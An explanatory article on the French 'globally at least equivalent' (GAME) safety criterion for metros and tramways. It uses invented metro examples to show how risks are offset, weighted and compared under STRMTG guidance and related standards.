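# Offsetting One Hazard Against Others Under "Globally at Least Equivalent" Safety Criteria

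## What a "globally at least equivalent" criterion compares

French authorities use the "globally at least equivalent" rule, or GAME (from the French *globalement au moins équivalent*), to judge the safety of new and modified guided transport systems such as metros and tramways. A project meets the rule if its overall safety at least equals that of existing comparable systems. "Globally" here means "overall", so a new system can be less safe than existing ones in some respects and still pass if it is sufficiently safer in others.

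Similar rules exist outside French rail. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed one. Developers of AI models face a comparable trade-off when a new model refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor but also contains more information that a malicious user could exploit.

### Hazards, risks and offsets

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a circumstance that can lead to an accident or other harm, from the accident itself. The International Electrotechnical Commission's current railway safety standard, *Railway applications* (2025), gives the example of a train that moves unintentionally. This hazard can lead to a collision if the train is already running too fast, or to a passenger's fall if the train moves when it should be standing still in a station. Several different causes can also produce the same hazard.

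Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. *Railway applications* (2001), a report on signalling safety by CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, uses much the same definition. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have added protective measures.

The reference system is the existing system or human performance that engineers compare the new system with. An offset means accepting an increase in one hazard because decreases in others outweigh it in the total.

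In a hypothetical example, a metro line has only two hazards: trains sometimes brake too late and hit the train ahead, and doors sometimes close on a passenger as the train leaves. A new line replaces drivers with automatic control, which brakes more reliably, but nobody on board watches the doors.

| Hazard | Existing line, ten years | New line, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 4 accidents × 2 people injured = 8 | 1 accident × 2 people injured = 2 |
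| Doors closing on passengers | 2 accidents × 1 person injured = 2 | 4 accidents × 1 person injured = 4 |
| Total injured | 10 | 6 |

The door hazard has doubled, but the total has fallen by 40 per cent. Doubling the door hazard adds two injuries, so the totals would have matched if injuries from late braking had fallen by only a quarter, from eight to six.

How much a hazard can grow depends on its initial share of the total. If a hazard makes up a share *p* of the reference total, doubling it requires all the other hazards together to fall by at least *p*/(1 − *p*). Doors account for a fifth of the injuries on the existing line, which gives the quarter just mentioned. If they had accounted for half, the new line would have had to eliminate late braking just to match the existing total. A criterion of this kind therefore requires less compensation for worsening a rare hazard than for worsening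 a common one by the same factor.

### Article 3 of the French decree

Article 3 of French decree 2017-440 of 30 March 2017, on the safety of guided public transport, requires "the overall level of safety" for users, operating staff and third parties to be "at least equivalent to the existing level of safety" (in translation). Third parties are people outside the system whom it can hurt, such as a pedestrian crossing a tram track. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, reproduces and interprets the article in its *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

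Article 3 names three groups of people but only one level of safety, so read literally, it does not require each group to be as safe as before. It does not permit every trade-off either, and STRMTG restricts which kinds of accident a project may offset against each other.

The article also lets a project choose its reference: either the existing level of safety, adjusted for changes in accepted good practice, or the level that comparable systems or subsystems achieve, in light of experience with them. Either reference changes over time. A city replacing a tramway from the 1980s could not simply match what engineers thought adequate then, because standards and technical guides have since changed. STRMTG describes equivalence as an aim of non-regression, meaning that safety must not fall below an objective the project has fixed beforehand.

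The rule applies to every new system and every modification, however small. However, the total considered in STRMTG's guidance does not include all the harm a transport system can do. It excludes suspicious packages, vandalism, and the workplace health and safety of operating and maintenance staff. If a design reduced passenger injuries by exposing maintenance crews to more injuries, at least part of that change could fall outside the comparison and under other rules.

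A French project normally proves its case with one or more of the three methods that STRMTG accepts, rather than with a table like the one above. The project can show that it complies with recognised good practice. Where no relevant good practice exists, it can compare itself with a reference system. It can also carry out an explicit risk analysis, which is necessary for innovations that have no reference system.

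The comparison method requires a reference system that state inspectors accept and that has a favourable operating record. The project must also show that it has found every difference between its own system and the reference. STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration inappropriate for a whole transport system because so many factors interact, but it accepts that numbers may be the best tool for a single function. The metro table therefore illustrates the logic of the criterion more than how it would be applied in practice.

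### The older wording, GAMAB

The railway standards EN 50126 (1999) and IEC 62278 (2002) used an older name for this criterion, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). Haugen and Rausand, two Norwegian specialists in risk analysis, write in their lecture slides *Risk Assessment* that a new guided transport system must offer a level of risk "globally at least as good as the one offered by any equivalent existing system".

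"Globally" means that the criterion applies to total risk rather than to each particular risk, so the distribution of risks may differ from one system to another. This makes offsets possible and gives the new system's designers some freedom to decide where safety improves and where it declines, provided that overall safety does not fall.

Haugen and Rausand conclude from the words "at least" that the criterion requires continuous improvement. The wording doesn't seem to support this, since a system exactly as safe as its predecessor is also "at least as good". The French decree provides a firmer basis for expecting progress, because its reference must follow good practice.

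GAMAB assumes that a risk society has already accepted, if only implicitly, should remain acceptable in future, an assumption Haugen and Rausand describe in general terms. Other criteria do not rely on this. Under "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a British principle, engineers keep looking for reductions even after the risk has dropped below the intolerable level. Germany has used "minimum endogenous mortality" (MEM), which starts from the rate at which people aged 5 to 15, the group least at risk, die from technology of all kinds. That rate is 2 in 10,000 per person per year, and a new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000. Neither criterion depends on how safe the previous system was, whereas GAME does and so inherits any flaws in that system.

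The current standards keep the idea under its newer name, GAME. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the second part of the revised EN 50126, places GAME alongside ALARP and MEM in Annex A, with separate headings for qualitative arguments and numerical risk targets. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. CENELEC has since amended the standard in *Railway applications* (2024); the draft it circulated for comment in 2023 did not change Annex A.

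IEC (2025) replaced the 2002 standard with a new edition in two parts. The second part again has an informative Annex A, which presents GAME as one example of a risk acceptance criterion. Its main text is also relevant to offsets because it states that, after setting safety requirements, engineers should assess the residual risk of the whole system, taking all identified hazards into account. IEC does not set the level that this risk must meet.

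### Positive risk balance

For automated driving, the obvious reference is the human driver. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on automated driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, stated in its rule 2 that authorities can justify licensing automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human drivers do. This requirement is called a positive risk balance.

The German rule is slightly stricter than GAME, the French rule, because it requires an automated car to be safer than human drivers, while GAME allows a metro to be only as safe as its reference system. Both rules allow one hazard to offset another because they compare totals. A car that caused a kind of crash human drivers almost never cause could still show a positive balance if it prevented enough of the crashes they cause every day.

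### Comparing each hazard separately

A different sort of criterion looks at hazards one at a time. Write *R*ᵢ for the risk from hazard *i* in the reference system and *R*ᵢ′ for the risk from the same hazard in the new one. A global criterion requires

Σ *R*ᵢ′ ≤ Σ *R*ᵢ

while a criterion that works hazard by hazard requires

*R*ᵢ′ ≤ *R*ᵢ for every *i*.

Any system that meets the second condition also meets the first, but a system can meet the first without meeting the second. The new metro line does so because its total is lower (6 against 10) but its figure for doors is higher (4 against 2). An entirely new hazard has a value of zero in the reference system, so it fails a hazard-by-hazard comparison at any frequency, but a global criterion allows it if reductions in other hazards offset it.

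Some engineers describe GAME in the stricter way. A footnote in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains it as a rule that accepts a new system if its differences from the existing one "do not introduce new risks or increase existing risks". That reading rules out offsets. It fits poorly with the legal texts, including one the white paper quotes. Article 5 of a French decree of 19 March 2012 required any change to the national rail network to keep the network's overall level of safety at least equivalent to what it was before. The reading also conflicts with STRMTG's position, which allows limited compensation. The footnote may reflect a practical habit, since an engineer who compares two systems difference by difference can most easily justify the new one when no difference adds risk.

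Fixed ceilings are another way to assess hazards separately. Haugen and Rausand cite a criterion from Norway's petroleum regulator, under which accidents should disable an installation's main safety functions less than once in 10,000 years *for each accident type*. An operator who exceeds that figure for fires cannot offset this with a lower figure for ship collisions. Below the ceiling, though, this approach is more permissive than a comparison with the past, because one accident type can become more frequent without any compensating gain.

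A global criterion can also turn into separate limits during a project. In the method in CENELEC's 2001 report, the railway authority first lists the hazards and gives each a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency it will allow. GAMAB-type methods derive these rates from the performance of existing systems, through statistics or analysis, without explicitly calculating the resulting risk. The supplier then works out the causes of each hazard and divides its rate among the functions and equipment involved. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), which succeeded the report, retains the GAMAB passage.

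While the authority is drawing up its list, it can offset hazards by allowing more of one and less of another. Once the list is final, a supplier whose doors exceed their allowed rate cannot justify this by showing that the brakes are better than required, unless the authority agrees to reopen the risk assessment.

In the metro example, both approaches have drawbacks. A hazard-by-hazard rule would reject the new line, so ten people would be injured every ten years instead of six. A global rule would accept the line, but twice as many passengers would be caught in doors, and they would not necessarily be the passengers spared a collision. The global rule would also rely on an estimate of door accidents on a line that has not yet opened.

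## How separate hazards are added into one total

To apply a global criterion numerically, engineers usually add up accidents as in the earlier metro table, but often count deaths instead of injuries. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, write the sum as

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the frequency of accidents of type *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of deaths in each one. Two systems rarely carry the same amount of traffic, so a comparison needs rates per unit of use, such as accidents per billion passenger-kilometres (one passenger travelling one kilometre makes one passenger-km).

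Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) applies this reasoning to speed restrictions in extreme weather. Slower trains are less likely to derail, but delays crowd stations and frustrate passengers, which leads to more passenger accidents and assaults on staff. A restriction makes the railway safer overall only if it reduces derailment risk by more than it increases these other risks.

### An invented metro

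Suppose a city replaces an old metro with a driverless one. The table gives deaths per billion passenger-km.

| Type of accident | Old metro | New driverless metro |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.2 accidents × 10 deaths = 2.0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Falls from the platform | 4 × 1 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Door trapping | 1 × 1 = 1.0 | 3 × 1 = 3.0 |
| Fire without staff on board | none | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |
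| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The new total is a seventh lower, so the new metro passes. Platform falls kill 3.5 fewer people, perhaps because the new stations have screens along the platform edge, and collisions kill one fewer. But doors kill two more people, and 1.5 die in a kind of fire that killed no one on the old metro, because this simplified example assumes that its driver could always get passengers out in time.

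The table lists accident frequencies, which designers have to work out from the hazards behind the accidents. *A Safety Allocation Methodology for a New Train Development* (Cozzarin, Guesdon and Roland, 2016) describes a method for this at the train manufacturer Alstom. Designers draw an event tree, a diagram that starts from a fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. They then divide the frequency of the fault by a "risk reduction factor" for each safeguard. If serious fires start on the new metro 5 times per billion passenger-km, and fire detection and remote evacuation each have a factor of 10, meaning that each fails one time in ten, then deadly fires happen 5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 times per billion passenger-km. The division is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one power cut could disable both, the true figure could be up to ten times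 higher.

Cozzarin and colleagues check train accident scenarios against a matrix of frequencies and severities, but deliberately do not add up the scenarios that lead to the same hazard. They cite a European rule under which a fault that could directly cause a catastrophe needs no further reduction if it happens at most once in a billion operating hours. Meeting this rule for each fault is a poor guide to the total, because a train with a hundred such faults could do so and still have a catastrophe every ten million hours.

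### The unit of use

Passenger-kilometres are a suitable unit for collision risk, because a passenger's risk increases with the length of the ride. They are less suitable for risks at doors and platform edges, because a passenger boards and gets off once per ride, however long it is.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose the average journey is 5 km on the old metro and 8 km on the new one. The old metro then has 35 deaths per billion journeys (7.0 × 5) and the new one has 48 (6.0 × 8), so the new metro fails. It would fail on this measure whenever its average journey was more than a sixth longer than the old metro's. Similarly, if the new trains were more than a sixth faster, they would have more deaths per hour of travel, even though a trip of any given length would be safer.

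Dividing deaths by train-kilometres creates the opposite problem. An operator who replaced each train with two half-length ones would halve the death rate without preventing any deaths.

A licensing authority usually wants to know how many people will die for a given amount of transport, and deaths per passenger-km is the closest measure of this. The French targets for driverless road transport are also accident rates, so they involve the same choice of denominator.

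### Converting injuries into deaths

British rail companies count injuries as well as deaths in a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI), which treats each injury as a fraction of a death. RSSB's *Why safety management needs to be evidence based* links this kind of common measure to substantial investment in safe walking routes for rail staff, because it let companies compare actions that affected different people in different ways.

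RSSB's *GB mainline railway* lists two sets of weights, an older one and the current one. For a passenger, they work out as follows.

| What happens to the passenger | Older weight | Current weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dies within a year | 1 | 1 |
| Goes from the scene to hospital and stays over 24 hours | 1/10 | 1/40 |
| Goes from the scene to hospital with a minor injury, leaves the same day | 1/200 | 1/40 |
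| Suffers a minor injury, does not go to hospital | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

The current scheme puts everyone who goes from the scene to hospital in one category, so a long stay now counts for a quarter as much as before and a short visit counts for five times as much as before.

Suppose the new metro's doors also injure 60 more passengers per billion passenger-km than the old metro's, and all 60 go to hospital with minor injuries and return home the same day. Under the older weights, these injuries add 60/200 = 0.3 to the new metro's total, which rises to 6.3 and stays below 7.0. Under the current weights, they add 60/40 = 1.5, so the total rises to 7.5 and the new metro fails.

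The current weights also depend on who is hurt. A broken arm counts as an eighth of a death for a member of staff on duty, but as a fortieth for a passenger who goes to hospital. A design that prevented a driver's broken arm but caused a passenger's would therefore lower the total. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the scheme changed on 21 January 2021 mainly to match the categories in Britain's current accident-reporting regulations. The difference therefore seems to result more from how those regulations classify injuries than from a judgement that passengers matter less.

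Economists have tried to base the weights on people's own preferences. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe a British survey that asked people to imagine a road injury that would kill them without treatment. Treatment A carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and otherwise left them with two weeks in hospital and a recovery lasting 18 months. Treatment B would restore normal health within days but had a higher risk of death, *p*. Interviewers looked for the value of *p* at which the respondent found the two treatments equally good. At that point, death is worse than the injury by a factor of

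(1 − 0.001) / (*p* − 0.001)

Someone who gave the mean answer, *p* = 0.041, would regard death as about 25 times as bad as the injury. A few respondents gave very high values, so the weight depends heavily on how analysts average the answers.

For British roads in 2010, the official values were about £1.65 million for preventing a death, £186,000 for a serious injury and £14,000 for a slight one. One death therefore equalled about nine serious injuries or 115 slight ones. The European Union's simpler rail measure, defined in *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* from its rail agency, ERA, counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death. It excludes slight injuries, so a new system could cause any number of them without affecting its total.

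### One accident killing thirty, or thirty accidents killing one

The plain sum treats thirty deaths in one fire as exactly as bad as thirty deaths in thirty separate falls. Some analysts instead raise the number of deaths in each accident to a power, α:

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ^α

An exponent of 1 gives the plain sum. An exponent above 1 represents an aversion to large accidents, because each additional death in the same accident adds more to the total than the last. If the exponent is 1.5, an accident that kills 30 people counts as much as about 164 accidents that kill one person each.

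With this exponent, collisions on the old metro contribute 6.3, platform falls 4 and doors 1, for a total of 11.3. On the new metro, collisions contribute 3.2, platform falls 0.5, doors 3 and fires 8.2, for a total of 14.9. The new metro now fails, although its design and expected number of deaths have not changed.

The verdict doesn't need such a steep exponent to change.

| α | Old metro | New metro | Verdict |
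|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.0 | passes |
| 1.2 | 8.2 | 8.0 | passes |
| 1.25 | 8.6 | 8.8 | fails |
| 1.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 | fails |

It switches at about 1.22, and it would be hard to argue that 1.25 is reasonable and 1.2 is not.

An exponent above 1 also makes averages misleading. Suppose half of the new metro's deadly fires kill 10 people and half kill 50. The average is still 30 and the plain sum 1.5. But with α at 1.5, fires contribute 9.6 instead of 8.2, because the larger fires gain more weight than the smaller ones lose. Analysts who use such weights need to know the full range of possible outcomes for each hazard.

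#### Reasons to give large accidents extra weight

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reproduces a comparison that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses to argue for giving extra weight to disasters that kill many people at once. One problem is certain to kill 200 people, and another has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would deal with the second problem first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. The argument is convincing for disasters that could destroy a country's institutions, but it is much less clear that it applies to a metro fire, after which the city would still have its hospitals, government and other trains.

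A more relevant argument for transport is that large accidents cause harm beyond the deaths themselves. The Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London killed about 30 people. According to HSE (2025), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the crash led to a public inquiry, raised doubts about the rail industry and its regulator, and had major cost and staffing consequences for HSE. Thirty separate deaths on station platforms would probably not have had these effects.

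Slovic and colleagues (1984), however, argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no function of the number of deaths can adequately represent such effects. People treat an accident partly as a signal of future trouble, so one that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes further accidents seem more likely or more serious. A fire that killed two people on a driverless train might damage public confidence more than a collision that killed ten on an old one. Slovic and colleagues recommend dropping the exponent and setting out the likely consequences of each accident in detail.

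#### Reasons to count every death equally

If the authority rejects the new metro because of its fire risk, it keeps a system with one more death per billion passenger-km. Most deaths on that system are from platform falls, which kill one person at a time. An exponent of 1.5 means accepting up to 164 of these deaths to prevent one fire that kills 30, which is difficult to justify to the passengers at risk of falling.

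The public does not seem to want extra weight on large accidents either. Many government agencies add it on the grounds that society is averse to such accidents, but Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, points out that they had no evidence that lay people wanted it. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 relevant results from surveys and experiments. Thirteen suggest that people put less weight on large accidents than the plain sum does, three suggest more, and three are mixed.

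In one of these surveys, on the London Underground, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent said the single accident would be worse, and 67 per cent said the separate accidents would be. Twenty-three per cent preferred to spend a safety budget on reducing large accidents. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84. With that value, the invented metros would score 6.4 and 5.1, so the new one would look even better than it does in the plain sum.

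One possible explanation is that people hold planners responsible for frequent small accidents but see a rare disaster as bad luck, as some of Rheinberger's respondents said. Another is that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the toll rises, which would be a poor reason to build their preferences into a safety rule.

The surveys also offer only hypothetical choices, and the wording can reverse the answer. In the best-known experiment, on a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78 per cent preferred a gamble to a certain loss when the researchers described the options in terms of deaths. When they described equivalent options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain outcome. Officials may also differ from the public. A group of 22 senior French administrators showed strong aversion to large accidents, although Rheinberger and Treich caution that they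 were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

On balance, the evidence gives little support for using public opinion to justify an exponent of 1.5, and somewhat more for keeping political consequences out of the engineer's total, which is roughly the British approach. ORR, the British rail regulator, tells companies to assess rare, severe accidents but leaves the social and political response to them to government and regulators. HSE, in guidance it has since withdrawn, likewise kept those wider concerns out of individual safety comparisons and dealt with them when writing the rules.

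### Frequency-number curves

Analysts can also avoid a single total by plotting a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. For each number of deaths *n*, the curve gives the frequency *F*(*n*) of accidents that kill at least *n* people. FN-curves normally use frequencies per year, so suppose each invented metro carries a billion passenger-km a year.

| Deaths in one accident | Old metro, accidents per year | New metro, accidents per year |
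|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5.2 | 3.65 |
| 10 or more | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 30 or more | 0 | 0.05 |

The new metro has fewer fatal accidents than the old one, and fewer that kill ten or more. But it has some accidents that kill more than ten, and the old metro has none. The two curves therefore cross, and neither system is better at every size of accident. A regulator can see this trade-off from the curves but not from a plain sum.

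Regulators judge whether a curve is acceptable by drawing a criterion line that it must not exceed. IGEM (2015), Britain's professional body for gas engineers, sets the maximum frequency at 0.01 events per year divided by the number of deaths. An event that could kill 50 people may happen at most once in 5,000 years, which matches a figure from HSE. IGEM states that its chart has "no specific provenance", so there is little support for the rest of the line beyond that one point.

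FN-curves usually have logarithmic scales on both axes, where IGEM's limit is a straight line with a slope of −1. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on such a line. A steeper line requires frequency to fall more as accidents get larger, so its slope works much like the exponent α.

The choice of slope can also change which of the invented metros is judged better. Evans and Høj score a system by the point where its curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it by most. If the line falls as 1/*n*^α, the score is the largest value of *F*(*n*) × *n*^α, divided by a constant. With α equal to 1, the largest values are 5.2 for the old metro and 3.65 for the new one, so the new metro is better. With α equal to 1.5, they are 6.3 and 8.2, so the new metro is worse.

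Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable decisions, because the result depends only on one extreme point of the curve, and that the lines are inconsistent. Evans and Høj demonstrate the inconsistency with two systems. System 1 has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years, and system 2 has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each just touches a limit of 1/*n*, so each scores exactly 1 and is barely tolerable.

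If the two systems become one, the limit should double to 2/*n*. The combined system has 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, which gives a score of 0.11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.55. It has 0.01 a year that kill 100, which gives 0.01 × 100 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Its overall score is the larger of these, 0.55, so it appears to be well within the limit, although nobody has made either part safer. A developer could exploit this by choosing where to draw the boundaries between systems.

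A sum does not have this flaw, because the total for two systems together always equals the sum of their separate totals. Evans and Verlander therefore prefer to minimise expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents, weighted by how bad each one is. Somebody must then choose the weights openly. FN-curves can still show a regulator which sizes of accident have become more common, even if a criterion line is a poor way to decide whether to accept them.

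### Fixing the weights before the result is known

Anyone who already has the accident figures for the two metros can decide whether the new one passes by choosing an exponent of 1.2 or 1.25. They could do the same by choosing journeys or kilometres as the unit, or by choosing the older or current British injury weights. Each option is defensible, so an outside reviewer might not notice that a developer had picked the one that favoured their design. The authority should therefore set the unit, the injury weights and the exponent before anyone calculates the totals, and preferably before the design is complete.

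The same weights must also apply to both systems. If the old metro's records used the older British weights and the new metro's forecast used the current ones, 60 minor hospital visits would count as 0.3 for the old metro and 1.5 for the new one. The new metro would look more dangerous only because the weights had changed.

Choosing the exponent early also helps designers. With an exponent of 1, the new metro could have up to 0.083 deadly fires per billion passenger-km and still match the old one, so a forecast of 0.05 leaves some room for error. With an exponent of 1.5, the limit is 0.028, and the design would need to cut deadly fires by a little over 40 per cent. A team that knew this at the start could plan better fire detection or keep an attendant on each train.

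## What French rail guidance lets a project compensate

The hypothetical driverless metro passes a test that simply adds up the risks, because its total falls from 7.0 to 6.0 deaths per billion passenger-km. A French project could not rely on that total alone, because section 2.1 of STRMTG's 2022 guide to GAME limits which safety gains a project may count and which shortfalls those gains may cover.

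The guide is not law, but a project that follows it can presume it complies with the regulations. A project may propose another method of proof, but an independent assessor must evaluate the method and state inspectors must formally accept it.

### Passengers who used to drive

A new tram or metro line usually attracts some people who would otherwise have driven, and driving is generally more dangerous. The line therefore prevents some road deaths, but STRMTG does not let the project count them because it believes this would inevitably lower the safety of future guided transport.

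Suppose the old metro has 7 deaths per billion passenger-km and driving has 20, and that a quarter of the travel on a new metro replaces car journeys. Before the new metro opened, the same travel caused

0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 20 = 10.25

deaths per billion passenger-km. If the project could count the road deaths it prevents, a new metro with 10.25 deaths would pass, although it would be 46 per cent more dangerous than the old one. The next project could take that metro as its reference and, with the same share of former drivers, justify 12.7 deaths. Each further project would move closer to 20, the rate for driving.

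The exclusion can lead to more road deaths. If a city finds the required safety measures too expensive and cancels the line, people who would have taken it keep driving. However, STRMTG's guide covers how safe a line must be, and a city can still count road deaths when it decides whether to build one and how much to spend. The objection to the exclusion is strongest when a project is so close to its budget limit that one more safety measure would stop it.

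### Collective and individual accidents

STRMTG classes accidents such as derailments, collisions and fires as "collective", and accidents such as a train striking a pedestrian or dragging someone along as "individual". A project may not use gains on individual risks to compensate for a shortfall on collective risks.

In the invented metro, collisions and fires are collective, while platform falls and door trapping are individual.

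| Deaths per billion passenger-km | Old metro | New driverless metro |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | 2.0 | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Individual | 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 | 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Individual risk falls by 1.5, which is three times the increase in collective risk. The guidance still does not allow screens along the platform edge to compensate for a train that passengers may be unable to leave in a fire.

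If *C* is the collective risk of the reference system, *I* is its individual risk, and *C*′ and *I*′ are the same risks in the new system, a plain global criterion requires only

*C*′ + *I*′ ≤ *C* + *I*

and STRMTG's restriction adds

*C*′ ≤ *C*

The restriction works in only one direction, since STRMTG does not forbid a project from letting individual risk rise in return for lower collective risk. A metro with a collective risk of 1.0 and an individual risk of 5.5 would meet both conditions, although more people would die in accidents that kill one person.

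#### Severity and public aversion

STRMTG treats collective accidents separately because of their severity and potential impact in the media, which it describes as a phenomenon of aversion.

Severity alone is a weak reason, because the plain sum already counts every death in a fire. Public aversion to large accidents is doubtful too, since most of the survey results that Rheinberger and Treich collected suggest the opposite. Media impact is a better reason, as the aftermath of the Ladbroke Grove crash illustrates.

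However, STRMTG's categories depend on the type of accident, not on the number of victims or the likely press coverage. A derailment at walking pace is classed as collective even if it injures nobody, while a collision between a tram and several pedestrians appears to be classed as individual.

The restriction is also stricter than any of the exponents in the previous section. With any of those, a large enough reduction in individual deaths could still compensate for a deadly fire. Under STRMTG's guidance, no reduction in individual deaths can compensate for higher collective risk. Even if the new metro eliminated all individual deaths and cut the total from 7.0 to 2.5, its collective risk would still be 0.5 too high.

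#### Redesign or rejection

Whether the restriction saves lives depends on how the city responds. In the invented metro, remote evacuation fails one time in ten. If engineers reduced this to one time in fifteen, deadly fires would drop from 0.05 to 0.033 per billion passenger-km, and deaths in those fires from 1.5 to 1.0. Collective risk would return to 2.0, and the total would be 5.5.

If the city cannot afford the improvement and keeps its old metro, the total stays at 7.0 deaths per billion passenger-km. Compared with accepting the new metro at 6.0, the restriction results in 0.5 fewer deaths per billion passenger-km if it leads to a redesign and one more if it leads to cancellation. If every death counts equally, the restriction saves lives on average only when redesign is more than twice as likely as cancellation. That seems plausible for a new line early in its design, when changing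 the evacuation system is still cheap, but less so for an old network with little money.

### Structural shortfalls and operating measures

STRMTG is more flexible about structural shortfalls, meaning weaknesses in what the project builds or buys. A project may compensate for one with a gain in another structural feature, or make it acceptable through an operating measure, such as a special maintenance or operating requirement. STRMTG says a project "can (and must)" deal with the shortfall, and the project must justify how it chooses to do so.

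Suppose a new tramway has to turn an unusually tight corner between two buildings, which makes a derailment more likely. The project could reduce the risk at that corner with a structural measure, such as equipment that slows the tram automatically, or with operating measures, such as a lower speed limit for drivers or more frequent rail inspections. Better door sensors would not offset this risk, because they prevent individual accidents and a derailment is a collective one.

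An operating measure works only as long as people carry it out. A city that builds a corner may depend on careful inspections for the next forty years. STRMTG partly addresses this by requiring the project to keep a traceable record of the safety requirements it passes on to operators and maintenance teams. It also counts operating and maintenance rules as part of the transport system, so an operator who later wanted fewer inspections would have to show that this change to the system met GAME.

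On the invented metro, putting an attendant on each train who could lead passengers out of a fire would be an operating measure, but it would also remove much of the financial reason for running trains without drivers.

### Proof for each potential accident

These restrictions allow some offsets, but the required proof limits them further. STRMTG divides that proof into two parts, and a project needs both.

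"Globally" corresponds to a systematic approach to safety, in which the project identifies the risks of the whole system, including those where subsystems meet, and sets safety requirements for each subsystem and each connection. "At least equivalent" corresponds to a justification that every measure meets its requirement. Neither involves adding up risks. If a project cannot prove that every measure meets its requirement, it must take compensating measures to demonstrate safety "with regard to each of the potential accidents" (in translation).

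"Globally" therefore refers more to how much of the system the engineers must examine than to a total of deaths. STRMTG acknowledges that the word gives projects "a certain flexibility", but only within the limits set out in section 2.1.

#### The three methods

All three methods of proof that STRMTG accepts deal with one item at a time. Binding technical regulations take precedence over these methods, and a project can depart from the regulations only where they allow it.

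STRMTG treats recognised good practice, such as standards and its own technical guides, as the minimum level of safety that it accepts without further justification. In its model table, one entry covers how train doors detect obstructions. The doors comply with the European standard EN 14752, so the project marks the entry "closed". A project could close every entry this way without knowing whether its total risk had risen or fallen.

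Under the comparison method, a project must assess each difference it finds and deal with it if necessary. In an explicit risk analysis, the project considers each potential accident and shows that the system meets a safety objective set in advance.

In the invented metro example, fires killed nobody on the old line, so any fire deaths would count as a shortfall in a comparison with that line. But the project could try to show that its fire detection and evacuation comply with current good practice, or that they meet an objective in an explicit analysis. If inspectors agreed, there would be no shortfall to offset. Under GAME as STRMTG applies it, inspectors can therefore reject an exchange that lowers total deaths, and they can also accept a new hazard without an offset.

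The European Union accepts the same three methods for significant changes to railways, under a regulation that the legal database Lexaris reproduces. To decide whether a change is significant, a railway must consider it together with all the safety-related changes to the same part of the system since the last full assessment. Otherwise a railway could avoid the full procedure by dividing one large change into several small ones.

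#### Why numbers alone are not enough

A German research project on driverless trains makes it easier to understand why STRMTG is reluctant to rely on numbers alone for a whole system.

The ATO-RISK project had to derive risk acceptance criteria for driverless main-line trains. Braband's *Vorgehensweise bei der Risikoanalyse Automatisches Fahren* lists the conditions in the project's contract. One was that the numerical results, such as tolerable hazard rates, should agree in order of magnitude, or at least not differ by a statistically significant amount.

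Collective risk on the invented metro rises by a quarter, from 2.0 to 2.5. If two sound methods can differ by a factor of two or three and still count as agreeing, neither can reliably detect an increase of that size. The restriction on collective risk would then be almost impossible to enforce by comparing totals. It is easier to enforce by asking what the driver used to do in a fire and what will replace that.

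The ATO-RISK project similarly used existing rulebooks as one of its acceptance criteria and compared human factors with those of today's staffed trains, according to *SRSS 2023 Tagungsband* (2023), the proceedings of a German conference on railway signalling.

### Which existing systems can serve as a reference

When a project proves its safety by comparison, the choice of reference system determines how safe it has to be. STRMTG requires a reference system that has operated for at least two years with no accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and prefers one that opened recently. Metros and tramways must each be compared with a system of their own kind, except for functions that the two share. The reference should be in France or, failing that, elsewhere in the European Union or in a country with equivalent rules.

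Two years is a short time to judge rare accidents. If the hypothetical driverless metro carried a billion passenger-km a year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of having no deadly fire in its first two years. The next project could then copy its weakness because its record looked clean. Counting near-accidents makes the test stricter. About ten serious fires would start in those two years, and on average one would go undetected. Inspectors who heard about that fire would have good reason to reject the metro as a reference, even if everyone got out.

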